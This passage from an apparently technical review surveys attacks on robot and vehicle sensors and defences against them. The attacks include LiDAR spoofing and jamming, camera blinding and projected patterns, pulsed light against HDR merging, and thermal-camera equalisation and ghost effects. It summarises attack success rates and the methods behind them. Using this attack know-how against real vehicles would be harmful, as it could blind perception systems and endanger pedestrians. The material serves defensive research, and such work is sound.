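| Recall, dense car | 48.0% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Recall, dense cyclist | 49.4% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recall, dense pedestrian | 48.0% | 56.9% | 95.2% |
| False-alarm rate, sparse test | 47.9% | 16.6% | 9.3% |
| Recall, sparse car | 54.4% | 53.5% | 85.4% |

CARLO did much worse here than in the 2020 results. It raised an alarm in almost as many clean scans as attacked ones, so its alarms were almost useless for telling the two apart. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to badly fitting boxes, and the nuScenes LiDAR also has half as many beams as KITTI's. Counting by scan rather than by object raises the false alarm rate too. If each scan contains 20 genuine cars and the check wrongly rejects 3% of them independently, 46% of attack-free scans will contain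 at least one false alarm. A builder comparing two published rates therefore needs to know whether they count objects or scans.

ADoPT did best, but on a LiDAR that delivers ten scans a second, its false-alarm rate of 4.5% still means a false attack alarm about every two seconds. Cho and colleagues also tuned the clustering separately for dense and sparse attacks, which an operator who doesn't know the type of attack in advance can't do. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to process a scan, or 0.7 seconds with some loss of accuracy. Like 3D-TC2, it was tested only on false objects that appeared in a single scan. If an attacker keeps an object in place for a second, it will also appear in the earlier scans used for comparison, unless the defence has removed the false points from the start.

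### What rain does to these checks

*Rain-Reaper*, a 2024 robotics conference paper, was by its own account the first study of LiDAR attacks and defences in rain. Capraru and colleagues parked a vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR beside an empty road and recorded 100 wet and 100 dry scenes. They inserted simulated cars into the recordings and ran Shadow-Catcher, a 2021 defence that inspects the area behind each object. A real object should leave this area empty, so points there suggest the object is fake.

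When an object was more than 5 metres away, the area behind it held about 300 ground points on the dry road and almost none on the wet road. A false car on the wet road therefore seemed to have a proper shadow, and Shadow-Catcher was ineffective beyond 10 metres. This is a serious gap for a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, which needs about 24 metres to brake on a wet road. A slow warehouse robot stops within a few metres, where the check still has some ground points to use. The experiment was not fully realistic, because the researchers inserted the cars in software and deleted the ground points behind them, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

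To choose the attack's points, a search algorithm tried many subsets of a car's points and kept those that object-detection software responded to most strongly. Twenty points were often enough where a conventional attack used 177, a reduction the paper reports as up to 8.8 times. In 100 KITTI scans without a real car at the chosen spot, the 20-point attack fooled two detection programs in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the program and the LiDAR.

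The 8.8-fold reduction in the number of points an attacker needs comes mainly from selecting the points, though rain also helps hide the attack. In the follow-up paper, Capraru and colleagues simulated two LiDARs, with 16 and 64 beams, in clear weather and in rain of 5, 15 and 30 millimetres per hour, and placed false cars 10 to 24 metres away. Twenty points were enough in clear weather too.

Rain hindered the attack at the far end of the range. With the 16-beam LiDAR in the heaviest rain, the attack's success rate at 20 to 24 metres fell to 20%, even counting very uncertain detections. Real cars were detected no more reliably at that distance, where they returned at most 19 points. With the 64-beam LiDAR, the attack succeeded every time by the same lenient standard. Rain also narrows the space where an attacker can receive the LiDAR's pulses without appearing in its scan, though at least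 6 metres remained in the calculations.

Neither paper measured false attack alarms in attack-free rain. The sequel's benchmark included no defences, because its simulator could not model wet roads. The argument that CARLO and ADoPT fail in rain is based on an analysis of how they work, because the researchers did not have access to complete versions of the software.

The analysis by Capraru and colleagues is persuasive for CARLO, whose quick test depends on points behind the car that a wet road removes. It is weaker for ADoPT, which compares scans over a single second. They calculate that a car 13 metres away returns about 100 points in rain of 10 millimetres per hour but only 50 in rain of 40, and that rainfall can rise from 2 to 12 millimetres per hour in under 30 seconds. They expect such changes to cause many false alarms, but within one second the rainfall would change by only a fraction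 of a millimetre per hour. Points that flicker from one scan to the next are a more likely cause of false alarms, and only a test in real rain would show how many there are.

The type of error depends on the defence. Shadow-Catcher treats ground with no returns as a sign that an object is real, so a wet road makes it miss attacks. Other defences look for objects that an attacker has erased and treat unexplained gaps in the ground returns as a sign of one, so a wet road could make them raise false attack alarms. The sequel predicts, but does not show, that snow and dense fog will thin out ground returns in a similar way when they wet the road, and that dust will make the returns noisy and patchy.

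### Jamming at road speed

Since those checks appeared, the threat has shifted towards jamming. Timing randomisation, now common in new LiDARs, makes it very hard to place false points precisely because the attacker can't predict when the LiDAR will fire next. Jamming doesn't need that precision, but until recently it worked only at short range and low speed, and pulse fingerprinting largely stopped it.

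Sato and colleagues overcame these limits in 2025. Jamming gets past fingerprinting by chance, because enough random pulses will include some with the right gap. On two commercial LiDARs with fingerprinting, ordinary jamming removed at most about 20% of the points in a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. A version adapted to the LiDAR's scan timing removed 100% of those points on one LiDAR and 96% on the other.

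They then drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a closed road towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The attack device, 10 metres from the pedestrian, tracked the car from up to 110 metres away. They made four runs at each of six speeds. At 60 kilometres per hour the results were:

| Distance from car to pedestrian | LiDAR without fingerprinting: attack success | Same LiDAR, no attack: pedestrian detected | LiDAR with fingerprinting: attack success | Same LiDAR, no attack: pedestrian detected |
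|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |

Jamming hid the pedestrian from the first LiDAR almost completely at distances down to 20 metres, the braking distance at that speed. For the second LiDAR, the effect is clear beyond 50 metres but harder to judge at 20 to 30 metres. Its software found the pedestrian there in only 49% of cases even without an attack, so a success rate of 50% is no evidence that jamming made a difference. In a further test, a small self-driving vehicle travelling at no more than 5 kilometres per hour failed to detect an inflatable car while being jammed and ran into it.

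Sato and colleagues think jamming should be easy to notice because its random points look unlike a normal scan. They suggest calculating the scan's entropy, a measure of its disorder. They did not test such a detector, so they give no false-alarm rate for snowfall, dust or an aisle full of other LiDARs, all of which also add disorder.

Much of the same team followed with *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), which combines attacks at high speed and long distance with a method for detecting them. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) describe the detector as an analysis of the LiDAR's raw waveforms. They call it effective, without giving figures, but object that most commercial LiDARs do not output this data.

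### What the raw waveform adds

A *full waveform* is a record of how much light reached the receiver at each instant after the LiDAR fired a laser pulse. The LiDAR's electronics normally pick out the highest peak, convert its arrival time into a distance and discard the rest. Jamming works because the attacker's pulses are usually higher than the true echo, but the true echo is still in the waveform.

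Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, argue that jammed points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone. This is consistent with Sato and colleagues, because noticing that a sector is jammed is much easier than deciding which of its points are real. Yoshida and colleagues' pictures support both views. Hardly any point in the jammed sector had a neighbour within 5 centimetres, a clear sign of trouble, yet two standard noise filters could not recover any objects.

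The waveform makes recovery possible because many modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so it reaches all the receivers together and leaves the same pattern of pulses in each. True echoes differ, because each laser hits a different part of the scene. Yoshida and colleagues' system, PULSAR-Net, works in three steps:

1. A neural network compares the waveforms recorded at the same moment and labels each part as background, true echo or attack pulse.
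2. The system blanks out the attack pulses.
3. It takes the highest remaining peak as the true echo and rebuilds the point cloud.

They trained it on 1,000 scenes each from KITTI and nuScenes, with simulated jamming added, and tested it on 100 more from each. When at least four lasers fired together, it placed 83% to 90% of points within half a metre of their true distance. With a single laser the figure was 68% to 73%, and with no defence it was about 3%. Subtracting the average waveform instead never restored more than 46% of points, because traces of the attack remained and true echoes shrank.

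The real-world test used a LiDAR, developed with a manufacturer, that outputs full waveforms and fires 96 lasers together. Jamming erased nearly every vehicle from its scans. PULSAR-Net recovered 92% of the erased vehicles while the LiDAR stood still and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 kilometres per hour. It processed about 32 scans per second on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for driving.

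PULSAR-Net repairs data and does not raise attack alarms, so these results include no false-alarm rate. A detector could still use the same trace, but identical pulses prove an external source, not intent. Light from another robot's LiDAR could also reach several receivers at once. Fog may also produce similar signals in neighbouring receivers, though it should appear as a broad hump soon after each shot, while jamming produces sharp pulses throughout the record. The main tests covered jamming only, so a sensible next step would be to test the network on fog and ordinary interference.

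Waveforms also help detect carefully placed false objects. Hu, Liu and colleagues, in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that an attacker can evade checks on the finished point cloud by making the false points consistent with their surroundings, so their detector works on the physical signal. A builder choosing a LiDAR should check whether it outputs waveforms, or at least several echoes per pulse, because software cannot restore this information later.

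### False walls and the robot's position

Attackers can also mislead a robot about where it is. Many robots find their position by matching each LiDAR scan with earlier ones, and a false wall can spoil the match. Nagata and colleagues simulated this attack from 100 positions on each of three courses. A false wall that appeared to move caused position errors of at least 3 metres in 87% of trials on average, against 23% for a fixed wall. In an indoor experiment with a real laser and an older type of LiDAR, the moving wall succeeded nearly every time against three positioning programs. The researchers expect LiDARs with timing randomisation or fingerprinting to resist the attack better.

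Their defence compares the robot's direction and speed as measured by the LiDAR with those from its inertial sensors, which measure the robot's own motion and receive no light. It doesn't need waveforms. If the weighted difference exceeds a threshold, the robot discards the LiDAR position, navigates by the inertial sensors and restarts LiDAR positioning once the attack is over. In simulated attacks on two validation courses, the defence achieved 96% precision and 97% recall. The researchers gave no false-alarm rate per hour of driving.

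They tested this defence against false walls but not smoke. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tunnel runs, smoke alone threw the LiDAR position estimate off by kilometres, which would produce the same disagreement with the inertial sensors. To call such a disagreement an attack, the robot needs further evidence from the scan, such as a sharp, bright wall. Smoke would instead leave dim points close to the sensor and cause a gradual loss of distant ones.

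## Checking a camera: glare and haze against blinding and projected light

A camera image contains no distances or echo times, so it gives a detector less information than a LiDAR scan does. But haze still obscures distant objects more than near ones, and glare is still strongest close to a bright light in the image. A disturbance that fits neither pattern needs another explanation, which may be an attack, a dirty lens or a passing ambulance.

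### What haze does to an image

The usual model of haze treats every pixel as a mixture of two kinds of light:

observed image = scene × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

"Scene" is the light the camera would record in clear air. "Airlight" is daylight or lamplight that the haze scatters into the lens. The distance to the object is d, and β is the extinction coefficient, written α in the LiDAR formula. With β = 0.02 per metre and d = 50 metres, t is 37%, so the pixel is 37% scene and 63% airlight. The LiDAR pulse in the earlier example kept only 13.5% because it crossed the same fog twice.

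Contrast shrinks by the same factor t. If two patches of a wall differ by 100 grey levels in clear air, they differ by 82 levels when the wall is 10 metres away, 37 at 50 metres and 14 at 100 metres. In this model, therefore, as distance increases, contrast falls smoothly and all colours drift towards the colour of the airlight.

Software can estimate t from a single image. One common method, the *dark channel prior*, assumes that in clear air almost every small patch of an outdoor picture contains a pixel with a value near zero in red, green or blue. Haze adds light to that pixel, and the amount added indicates t. The assumption fails for white walls and lamps. Neural networks such as DehazeNet instead learn to estimate t for each pixel. A robot that also has distances from a map or a second camera can check whether t falls with distance as it should. The resulting estimate of β can also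 help check a LiDAR.

Some disturbances cannot fit the model. Haze has sharp edges only where the distance to the scene changes abruptly, so it can't produce a crisp bright patch in the middle of a flat wall. It also can't make one region flicker while the rest of the picture stays still, or shift one sign's colour towards green while everything around it turns grey. Drifting smoke fits the model less well because β varies across the picture, but a plume usually has soft edges and changes over seconds. At night the airlight varies too, because each lamp lights up the fog around it.

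Researchers still use the model to make artificial fog for tests. *Lost in Fog* (2026) applied a version of it to the camera images of driving software, with coefficients of 0.3 for light haze (visibility about 500 metres) and 0.7 for dense fog (about 100 metres). These can't be values of β per metre, since a β of 0.3 would leave only 5% of the contrast at 10 metres. A builder who borrows artificial fog should check what its settings mean in metres, or they may train the detector on unrealistic fog.

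### What glare does to an image

In a perfect camera, a distant lamp in sharp focus would light up a single pixel. In a real one, some of its light scatters in the lens or bounces around inside the camera and lands on other pixels. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this with a *glare spread function*, which gives the light that reaches a pixel r pixels away from the source:

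g(r) = p₁·δ(r) + p₂·exp(−p₃·r^p₄)

The δ term is the sharp image of the lamp. The other term is a halo that fades with distance from the lamp. The four parameters p₁ to p₄ depend on the lens and camera, and Alam and colleagues fitted them by photographing a light through a 2-millimetre hole at many exposure times. The halo can stretch from one corner of the picture to the opposite corner.

Glare harms an image in three ways. Pixels close to the source *saturate*: they reach their maximum value and lose all detail. Farther out, *veiling light* spreads over the image and lowers its contrast. Reflections between lens surfaces produce *ghosts*, which are pale copies of the source or the lens opening. In an ordinary lens, ghosts lie on a line through the source and the centre of the image.

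Veiling light looks much like haze because both add light to the scene, and Alam and colleagues suggest that haze-removal methods may also help against glare. Haze and veiling light differ in where the added light falls. If a nearby pallet and a distant wall appear equally close to the sun, they receive about the same veiling light, but haze would affect the wall far more.

### Predicting and detecting glare

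Sun glare comes at predictable times of day. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) distinguishes direct glare, when a low sun shines into the lens, from indirect glare, when sunlight reflected off the road washes out lane markings. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) puts the critical hours at 6 to 8 a.m. and 5 to 7 p.m., and reports a 35% drop in detection accuracy once more than a quarter of a sign's area is saturated.

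Fixed hours are a crude guide because the time of sunset varies with season and latitude. A robot that knows the date, its location and its heading can calculate where the sun should appear. Suppose a level camera with a view 50 degrees wide and 35 degrees high faces a compass heading of 240 degrees, and the sun is at 250 degrees, 8 degrees above the horizon. The sun should then appear 10 degrees right of centre and 8 degrees above it, well inside the picture. If the robot drives down a 5-degree slope, the camera tips forward and the sun appears 13 degrees above centre. A blinding light on the left of this picture isn't the sun, though it could be the sun's reflection in a window.

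*Robust Glare Detection* (Esfahani and Wang, 2021) describes an earlier method by Andalibi and Chandler that combined such a calculation with the image's appearance. The method could find the sun but not reflections or several lights at once. Indoors, a map of lamps, skylights and loading doors could serve the same purpose as the calculation.

Most glare detectors use only the image. The weather survey by Zhang and colleagues describes one for the cameras around a car. It converts the colours, picks out pixels that are bright for their surroundings, filters the shapes by geometry and groups them into blobs, with a neural network trained for the task. Esfahani and Wang looked for regions with high brightness, little colour and little local contrast. They multiplied these three properties into one map, then gave the map and the original image to a neural network that marked the glare pixel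 by pixel.

They tested the network on 200 pictures found by searching the web for "glare" and "sun glare". In the version with the best precision, 51% of the marked pixels were glare, and it found 65% of the glare. Another version found 76%, but only 45% of its marked pixels were glare. The first version's overall accuracy of about 90% is higher only because most pixels in a picture contain no glare. Because the searches were for pictures with glare, we can infer little from the results about false alarms in ordinary scenes. *GLARE* (2022) contains photographs of traffic signs in sun glare, which would make good attack-free test data.

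A glare detector detects when a bright light is spoiling the image, but it would flag an attacker's lamp as readily as the sun. Checking whether the glare matches the sun's calculated position gives more useful evidence of its source. A match doesn't prove that the sun is the cause, because an attacker can stand with the sun behind them.

### Traces of deliberate light

A blinding attack saturates part or all of the picture. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) also describes bursts of light that disrupt a camera's automatic exposure, which then needs 1 to 6 seconds to settle. A car leaving a tunnel also disturbs the exposure, but more gradually and only once. The paper surveys experiments that worked at 50 to 200 centimetres from the camera, and more recent ones have worked from several metres away.

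Other attacks project a pattern of light onto an object, which can make software misread a sign while the rest of the picture stays normal. The pattern has sharp edges and can appear instantly. It can only add light, so a patch that becomes darker than before has some other cause, such as a shadow. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) misled sign-recognition software at distances of up to 20 metres with near-infrared patterns, which many cameras record but a guard inspecting the sign would not see. A second camera with a filter that blocks infrared should show a clean sign, and comparing the two pictures would reveal the pattern.

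The timing of a flicker can help identify its source, but it is easy to misread because a camera samples the scene at its frame rate. Mains lamps in much of the world flicker 100 times a second. A camera taking 30 short exposures a second records this as 10 flickers a second, because 100 is 10 more than 3 × 30. Many cameras also read out the image row by row (a *rolling shutter*), so a fast flicker appears as horizontal stripes. Attackers can create these stripes on purpose, but cheap LED lamps also produce them. Stripes that have appeared in the same aisle every night for a month probably come from a lamp.

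By moving, a robot can often tell apart causes that look alike in a single frame. Dirt on the lens stays on the same pixels wherever the robot goes. The sun and all other lights move across the picture when the camera turns, but only nearby lights shift noticeably when the robot drives straight ahead. If it drives 10 metres, a lamp that was 20 metres directly to its side shifts by 27 degrees.

| Cause | Position in the image | When the robot moves | Colour | Timing |
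|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog or smoke | Widespread, stronger with distance | Follows distance | Drifts towards the airlight | Changes over seconds or minutes |
| Low sun | Around the calculated position, or a reflection | Shifts only when the camera turns | White or yellowish | Steady |
| Dirt on the lens | Blurred patch | Stays on the same pixels | Dull | Steady until cleaned |
| LED or mains lamp | Stripes, or the area it lights | Lamp stays in the world, stripes follow image rows | That of the lamp | Fixed rhythm against the frame rate |
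| Emergency light | On a vehicle, with a halo | Follows the vehicle | Usually blue, red or amber | Often about once a second |
| Blinding | Around a source, or everywhere | Follows the source | A single pure colour if a laser | Steady or in bursts |
| Pulsed light against exposure merging | Whole image or bands | Follows the source, if visible | Image may darken | Varies from frame to frame |
| Projected pattern | Sharp shape on a surface | Follows the surface | Adds light only | Can appear instantly |

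Most of these entries are based on optics rather than side-by-side tests, and an attacker can imitate several of the benign rows. Projected light can also be benign. Many forklifts cast a blue spot or a red line on the floor to warn people, and this would match the last row almost perfectly in a warehouse.

### High dynamic range: a defence and a target

*High dynamic range* (HDR) imaging lets a camera record very bright and very dark areas in the same image. Many HDR cameras take several pictures in quick succession, with short exposures for the bright areas and long ones for the dark areas, and merge them.

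Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether this helps against blinding. They put a stop sign 10 metres from a small camera and aimed a laser at the lens from just below the sign. Object-detection software gives each find a confidence score between 0 and 1:

| Object | No laser | Laser, HDR off | Laser, HDR on |
|---|---|---|---|
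| Stop sign beside the laser | 0.9996 | Not detected | 0.9895 |
| Second stop sign | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 |
| Building mistaken for a train | No | Yes, 0.9923 | Yes, 0.9672 |

With HDR, the software again detected the sign it had lost, and it never lost the second sign. But whenever the laser was on, it mistook a building for a train, with or without HDR. The test covered a single scene, so it shows that HDR can help but not how often.

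Two years later, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that the merging step is a weak point. Merging relies on the lighting staying constant while the camera takes its series of exposures. A pulsed light can affect some exposures more than others, so the camera merges mismatched images. The results differed by camera and included darkening, overexposure and glare. Darkening is the strangest of these effects, because the attack adds light.

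Domeke and colleagues tested eight cameras and compared their attack with a steady light and with randomly timed flashes. Relative to the steady light, 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera became extremely dark. The Wyze camera switched on its own night lighting in all 10 attack trials and in none of the 20 control trials. A camera without HDR also darkened somewhat, so HDR's merging of exposures doesn't fully explain the darkening. The effect weakened with distance and in brighter surroundings.

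They also aimed the light at the camera of a parked car running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, from 3 metres away. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23.0% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter. The display normally showed a green path, or a red one when an object blocked the way. Under attack it showed neither. Because the car stayed parked, the test doesn't show how it would have driven.

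Their proposed defence checks each exposure before merging and discards any whose brightness is too far from its expected value. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never discarded a clean one. The median brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. But the test corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and Domeke and colleagues warn that sudden harmless changes in lighting may cause the same inconsistency. Flickering LEDs are known to disturb HDR cameras, so the check may raise false alarms on a real street at night. It also took 109 milliseconds per image in unoptimised code, while a camera running at 30 frames per second produces an image every 33 milliseconds. Most commercial cameras don't give outside software access to the separate exposures. A builder could instead choose a sensor that captures bright and dark areas simultaneously, because this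 attack does not target that type of sensor.

### Emergency lights, the main hard benign case

An ambulance's emergency lights flicker like an attack and can make software fail to detect objects, though nobody intends harm. Feldman, Shams and colleagues studied this effect in *PaniCar* (2025) after 16 crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged hit parked emergency vehicles.

In a basic experiment, the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 filmed a car for 30 seconds, with the car's blue and red emergency lights off for the first half and on for the second. Four object-detection programs searched each frame for the car. Their confidence stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but fluctuated with the lights on, falling below 0.4 in three of the programs. In one pair of frames from the Tesla camera, one program's confidence dropped from 0.98 with the lights off to 0.03 with them on.

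Feldman and colleagues found similar swings in footage from seven commercial driver-assistance systems and a smartphone. To confirm that the light was responsible, they measured a blue emergency light with a light sensor. It flashed about 1.3 times per second, and the programs' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. At 30 frames per second, one cycle lasts about 23 frames, which is too long for defences that average over only a few frames to smooth out. Three tracking programs, which should bridge short gaps in detection, did not compensate for the losses either.

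The pattern of the lights made a large difference. With one blue set, the detector still found the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90% of frames, but with a red and blue set, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. In a separate test, darkness reduced the detector's lowest confidence from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59. The researchers did not have Tesla's detection software, so the experiments offer only a possible explanation of the crashes.

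Flicker and lost detections together are not enough to justify an attack alarm. A detector that relied on them could raise a false alarm at every roadside emergency, or at every warehouse forklift with a flashing beacon. Matching the rhythm of the light to that of the lost detections shows that the light caused them, but not whether anyone intended it. Better evidence that the light is harmless would be a vehicle under it, a siren, or a fleet record that places a forklift there. Even this evidence can mislead, since anyone can buy emergency lights, and Feldman and colleagues consider attackers who do.

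Their remedy, Caracetamol, improves detection but doesn't try to identify what caused the flare. One neural network removes the flare from the image, a detector retrained on emergency lights searches the cleaned image, and the system combines the results with those of the original detector. With two of the detectors tested, average confidence in detecting the car rose by 0.20 and the lowest confidence values rose by 0.33, while the system ran at 30 to 50 frames per second.

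### Defences that treat weather and attacks alike

The defence by Joshi and colleagues also aims to keep recognition working whatever the cause. It uses two forward-facing cameras, one with a view 50 degrees wide and one with a narrower view of 25 degrees for distant signs. In the 2026 journal version, Joshi and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Reduce the number of colour levels and smooth each image slightly, which removes some finely tuned alterations.
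2. Soften the recognition software's confidence scores, so that small changes to the image have less influence.
3. Compare the cameras' uncertainty and use the result of the more certain one. The measure is entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability given to each possible sign. It is low when one sign gets nearly all the probability.
4. Let 5 to 7 consecutive frames vote, with more weight for sharp, high-contrast frames.

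On 30,000 test frames, the share of signs and lights that the system missed or misread fell from 37.4% to 18.2%. The paper calls this share the "attack success rate", but it also counts errors caused by rain, glare and dirt, so the drop may reflect better handling of those conditions rather than of attacks. Against attackers who knew the defence, the rate fell from 42.1% to 26.4%.

The system raises no attack alarm, so it has no false-alarm rate. It also doesn't use lasting disagreement between its two cameras, which could help identify the cause because fog affects both cameras, while a narrow laser beam may hit only one. Choosing the camera result with the higher confidence is risky if an attack produces wrong results with high confidence. Voting delays the result by up to 233 milliseconds, in which a car at 95 kilometres per hour travels about 6 metres.

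Some attacks are designed to look like ordinary lighting. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests its defence against artificial shadows and against light patterns that imitate sunlight, headlights and reflections. The position and timing of the light may then be the only evidence of an attack.

### Do adversarial-input detectors mistake weather for attacks?

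An *adversarial input* is an image that someone has altered to mislead recognition software, often too subtly for people to notice. Many detectors for such images respond to anything that confuses the software, which limits their use as attack alarms. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason, arguing that errors under attack and errors under random corruption are two forms of the same weakness.

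The detector in *AdvCheck* (2023) measures how strongly the software's output reacts to small changes in the image. It flagged attacked images, but also unattacked ones that the software had misread because of simulated weather. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) presents a single detector designed to catch both kinds of error. Such a detector suits a robot that only needs to know when to distrust its camera. If it were used as an attack alarm, every flag on an unattacked image misread because of fog would be a false alarm.

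Other detectors aim to ignore harmless corruption, so it matters which images they are tested on. *Feature-Filter* (2021) tested its detector on images with three kinds of random noise, but kept only those that the software still recognised correctly. This left out the hard cases, in which harmless noise causes a mistake.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) used CIFAR-C, a collection of small pictures with artificial corruptions that include fog, frost and changes in brightness. For random noise, it reports an accuracy of 96.43%, a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.96. If half the test images were attacked and the other half merely noisy, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3% per attack-free image. At that rate, a camera delivering 30 frames a second would raise nearly one false alarm every second. The result for noise can't be used to predict the rate for fog or glare,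 because noise changes each pixel independently, while fog and glare change large areas smoothly. A builder needs a separate false-alarm rate for each.

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats ordinary artificial fog and fog patterns optimised to cause mistakes as separate conditions, as such tests need to, although its goal is correct recognition and not an alarm. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combines altered stop signs with glare and fog in simulation.

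A defence can also do harm in clear weather. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested NutNet, which looks for regions that differ from normal images and treats them as hostile patches. NutNet partly resisted the attack, but with it in place the recognition software detected only 4% of unaltered signs.

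## Checking a thermal camera: natural heat against planted heat

In a warehouse filling with smoke, the thermal camera may be the last of the robot's three sensors still producing a usable image. Attacks on it also look more like everyday conditions than attacks on the other two do, because the sun, engines and fires give off the same kind of radiation as a planted heater.

### What a thermal camera adds, and what degrades it

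Starr and Lattimer (2014) compared eleven cameras and range sensors in fire smoke. Thermal cameras and radar did best in dense smoke below 100°C and in thin smoke above 250°C. A pair of thermal cameras located objects to within 10% of their true distance however thick the smoke was, while LiDAR distances became unreliable once visibility fell below 4 metres. That hardware is now old, but the reasons for carrying a thermal camera have not changed. Carmichael and Skinner (2026) note in *TRGS-SLAM* that thermal cameras see through smoke, work in darkness, need little power and cope with sudden changes in lighting.

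A later fire test shows where the advantage ends. For Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka (2023), in *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel*, the team burned car tyres in front of ten boards standing 15 to 66 metres from the sensors. The LiDAR lost all ten boards within three minutes. The thermal camera could nearly always see the five electrically heated discs on the boards, but it had three kinds of trouble:

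- Flames and plumes of very hot smoke dazzled it for moments at a time.
- A bare metal frame reflected so much heat that it spoiled the measurement of the disc beside it, and the team had to tape it over.
- The boards themselves were almost invisible at first, because they had the same temperature as the tunnel. They appeared only as the fire warmed them.

People can disappear in the same way. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) notes that contrast collapses when a person wears heavy clothing or stands in front of a warm surface, such as a sun-warmed wall. In *Multispectral State-Space Feature Fusion* (2025), detection software made the opposite error and mistook objects with a similar heat pattern for people.

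The camera also has faults of its own. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) describes trails behind moving objects, which appear because the pixels take time to warm and cool, and brief interruptions while a shutter closes for recalibration. A detector should treat these interruptions as transient faults, which the camera's log, if it has one, can confirm. *PL-LIT* (2026) singles out automatic gain control, which rescales the brightness of the whole image as the scene changes. This rescaling is a serious problem for robots that navigate by thermal camera, even without an attacker.

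### Three ways a heat source disturbs the image

In *The Heat is On*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues traced three weaknesses in thermal cameras to how they form and process images.

**Contrast equalisation.** The raw image distinguishes 16,000 or more levels of heat, but detection software usually receives only 256 grey levels. *Equalisation* decides how to share them out. Most things in a street have similar temperatures, so a good method spends many grey levels on that crowded range. In some scenes, however, the cameras responded almost linearly and spread the grey levels evenly from the coldest point to the hottest:

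grey level = α × 255 × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

Here I is the pixel's raw value, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest raw values in the image, and α is a constant, 0.83 for one camera. A single very hot object raises I_max and makes everything else darker. Suppose raw values rise linearly with temperature, the coldest point is at 20°C, a person is at 32°C and the hottest point is at 36°C. The person's grey level is then 159. If a lamp at 240°C comes into view, the person's grey level falls to 12.

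The measurements are consistent with this. A pedestrian's brightness fell by 91% with a heat lamp 2 metres from the camera, and by 50% with the lamp 20 metres away. The pedestrian's position made no difference.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues studied *plateau equalisation*, a common method that counts the pixels at each raw value and caps each count at a set limit. They attribute the linear response to scenes so varied that no count reaches the limit. With a limit of 2,500, no count reached it in between 19% and 61% of the images in three public collections. The explanation is open to doubt, because in the textbook version of the method a limit that no count reaches gives full equalisation, not a linear response, though the cameras may use a different version. The dimming was measured directly and does not depend on the explanation.

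**Recalibration.** Each pixel's reading drifts as the camera warms and cools, so every few minutes the camera works out a new correction for each pixel. Many vehicle cameras do this without a shutter. They average recent frames, on the assumption that a changing scene evens out:

new estimate = ω × latest image + (1 − ω) × previous estimate

If something hot stays in one part of the picture, some of its heat enters the correction. After the object leaves, the camera keeps subtracting that heat, which leaves a dark patch in the object's shape until the next recalibration. The patch darkens gradually because, with ω at 0.2, the value measured for one camera, the estimate needs ten updates to cover 89% of the way to a new level.

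Reflections inside a thermal camera's lens can create a ghost, a false image of a hot object on the opposite side of the picture's centre. If the object is at (x_s, y_s) and the centre is at (x_o, y_o), the ghost appears at (2x_o − x_s, 2y_o − y_s). In a picture 640 pixels wide and 512 high, an object at (100, 400) has its ghost at (540, 112). Ghosts in ordinary cameras often take the shape of the lens opening, but ghosts in thermal cameras keep the shape of the object, so they can look like people.

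### How often the cameras were fooled

The team tested three cameras with three detection programs (YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN), all adapted to thermal images. They mounted the cameras on a ground robot moving at up to 10 kilometres per hour and on a car at 40. At the higher speed the results were:

| Camera | Pedestrian missed, through equalisation | False obstacle reported, through recalibration |
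|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | At least 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | At least 83.6% |

The team tested ghosts with the Boson only. With the camera standing still, 61% to 100% of night images contained false detections, depending on the distance and which of the three detection programs was used. With the camera on the robot moving at 2.5 kilometres per hour, the figure was 24% to 76% across the three programs.

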